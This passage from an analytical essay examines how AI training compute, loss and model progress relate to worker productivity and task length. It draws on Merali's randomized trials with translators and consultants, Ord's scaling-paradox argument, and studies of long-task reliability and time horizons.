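Merali randomly assigned models to translators, but models with more training compute may also have had better data or post-training. The estimated effect of compute includes any effect of those differences. It also depends on how time is measured in the regression. The 12.3% reduction comes from using seconds, while using the logarithm of time on the same data gives a reduction of about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 15%. The models' training compute varied by a factor of just over 100.

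### Consultants, data analysts and managers

A second paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a similar trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's error-filled report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece, then write the analyst a feedback email. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work, or $30 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

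| Effect of ten times the training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | About 6% less, could be chance |
| Grade out of 7 | 0.25 higher | No clear change |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | $0.19 higher | $0.22 higher, could be chance |

The estimated 6% reduction in time has a 95% confidence interval from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase, so the trial does not show that models with more compute save any time. The estimate comes from only 316 AI users. If the true effect is 6%, a similar trial would need about 2,400 AI users for an 80% chance of detecting it.

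The result for release date looks firmer, at about 8% less time for each year of progress in models, but some or all of that gain may be the difference between having a model and having none. The calculation included the control group, about a third of the sample, and treated its members as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If every model had come out two years after ChatGPT and saved the same 15% of the time, a line from the control group to the AI users would still show about 8% less time per year.

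Merali uses both estimates to divide progress between compute and everything else. Training compute grew about sixfold a year among these models. At a 6% time saving per tenfold increase, that accounts for 4.8% less time a year. The total is 8.3%, which leaves 3.5% for better algorithms, better data and users' learning. The paper gives the split as 56% to 44% in one place and 58% to 42% in another. Neither is reliable, because the confidence interval for compute allows any split from 0 to 100%, and the total includes the control group while the compute estimate excludes it.

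Merali reports that having any model at all raised earnings per minute by 81% before bonuses, but this compares the increase with a baseline of $0.69 that applies to one reference task. The control group averaged $0.98 per minute, and AI users earned 50% more than that. Average time per task fell by only 6%, within the margin of error, so much of the rise in earnings probably came from people who finished very quickly.

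These corrections would lower the paper's estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The estimate is the product of the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and a productivity gain of 175%, which combines the 81% with five years of 8% yearly savings. Starting from 50% instead of 81% gives about 14%. Leaving out the yearly savings as well gives 6%.

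Merali had graders mark answers that the models wrote by themselves on the trial's analytical tasks, which needed no outside tools. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above 6, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. But people working with a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the drafts of weak models and made those of the strongest models worse. A model can therefore become much more capable without its user producing better work. This isn't true of every job, since the translators' grades did rise with compute. It may also change when models do whole tasks themselves, because the participants had only a chat window with limited access to tools.

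### An illustration: from compute to loss to working time

The scaling law predicts how much loss falls when compute rises tenfold. Combining this prediction with the trial results gives an estimate of the time saved for a given fall in loss. The estimate is only illustrative, because the trials did not measure the relationship between loss and time saved.

Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla and uses ten times the compute to multiply both model size and data by √10, or 3.16. Under the original fit, the size term falls from 0.085 to 0.058 and the data term from 0.142 to 0.102, so the loss falls by 0.067 nats per token. Under the refit, it falls by 0.053. The 2020 scaling law for compute has no floor and an exponent of 0.050, so the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is a fall of 0.21 from Chinchilla's loss of 1.92.

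If a fall of 0.067 nats in loss cuts the translators' time by 12.3%, and equal falls in loss cut the time by equal proportions, then a fall of 0.01 nats multiplies their time by 0.877^(0.01/0.067), or 0.981, which is a 1.9% reduction. The table shows the same calculation for each scaling law and trial.

| Scaling law | Fall in loss for ten times the compute | Time saved per 0.01 nats, translators | Time saved per 0.01 nats, other professionals |
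|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.21 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.067 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.053 | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The choice of scaling law alone changes the estimate by a factor of four, and for the other professionals the true value could be zero. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the company's account of its own models, gives newer loss figures of 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 bits per byte at successive tenfold increases in compute. These falls of 16% and 9% are closer to the 11% of the 2020 law than to the roughly 3% of the Chinchilla formula, but Magic measured them on different text, so they don't settle which law to use.

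The calculation also needs several assumptions:

- The 13 models in each trial followed a scaling law fitted to other models, and their developers divided compute between size and data in about the same way as Chinchilla's.
- More compute saved time only by lowering the loss. This is doubtful, since o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o at the same loss.
- Loss on general web text stands in for loss on the text that matters, such as Hindi translations.
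- A fall of 0.01 saves the same proportion of time at every level of loss.

The second assumption is the weakest. A trial could avoid it by giving workers several models with known losses and identical post-training.

### The cost of lowering the loss

Toby Ord argues that loss improves extremely slowly in relation to what developers spend on it. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, which is 1/20,

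compute = k × accuracy²⁰

where k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. In the 2020 experiments, lowering the loss from 6 to 3 did take about that much. Better algorithms make k smaller, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate Ord uses, but they leave the exponent of 20 unchanged. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord said that the next halving would take another factor of a million, and that for the one after that "probably it's game over".

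The factor of a million comes from counting the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Halving a loss of 3 would give 1.5, which is below both estimates of the floor for Chinchilla's text. The Chinchilla formula implies that halving just the excess loss, the part above the floor, takes about 50 to 95 times the compute. Returns still diminish, because each halving removes half as much loss as the one before, but far less severely than Ord's figure suggests.

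Ord's argument is about technical measures of quality, and he accepts that real-world impact may scale much better. A small fall in loss could be worth an enormous cost if it made a model useful for much more valuable work.

### Small improvements and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how this could happen. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is

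H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising an AI agent's accuracy on each step from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Ord himself has proposed a similar model. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), it assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task.

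The formula alone doesn't answer Ord's argument. Since −ln p is the model's loss on a step, H is 0.69 divided by that loss. Halving the loss therefore only doubles the length. If each halving took a million times the compute, longer tasks would need as much extra compute as Ord's argument implies. The reply works only if loss on the steps that decide success falls proportionally much faster than the average loss.

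That is plausible because the average loss includes uncertainty about wording that no model can remove, while a sum or a file name may have only one right answer. Suppose one token in 100 is a decisive step, and the loss on those tokens falls from 0.02 to 0.01 nats. The model can then complete tasks twice as long, but its average loss falls by only 0.0001 nats.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven openly available models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on a simple long task. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, which supports the claim that extra scale has benefits that don't show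 up in short tests.

The assumption of constant accuracy failed, however, because models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but having them reason before answering did. Reasoning also let models do longer tasks in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Because these are two versions of one model, lower pretraining loss does not explain that gain.

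### Studies that use something other than loss

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to relate loss to work done, the length of tasks completed, or revenue. The closest studies use compute, a capability index or money instead of loss.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to predict METR's time horizon from compute. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. In their model, its growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The model bears on Ord's argument because it makes progress on long tasks depend on continued growth in spending.

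Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on Epoch AI's index (ECI) doubles the time horizon at 80% reliability. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's version of the index, the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 would mean that o1 could complete tasks about eight times as long, with no change in loss.

Naam's main point is that such estimates fail on real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The index implies tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. Converting loss into an index score, and the score into hours of work, would add this error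 to all the others.

Tests built from paid tasks avoid some of these conversions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three such tests, including OpenAI's GDPval. Brand and Burnham expect scores to rise with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could take over a whole profession. METR (2026) has proposed a monetary measure for one kind of work, improving systems that people have already optimised heavily. The measure includes the cost of labour and of computing for experiments, but covers only what AI achieves on its own, not what people achieve with its help.
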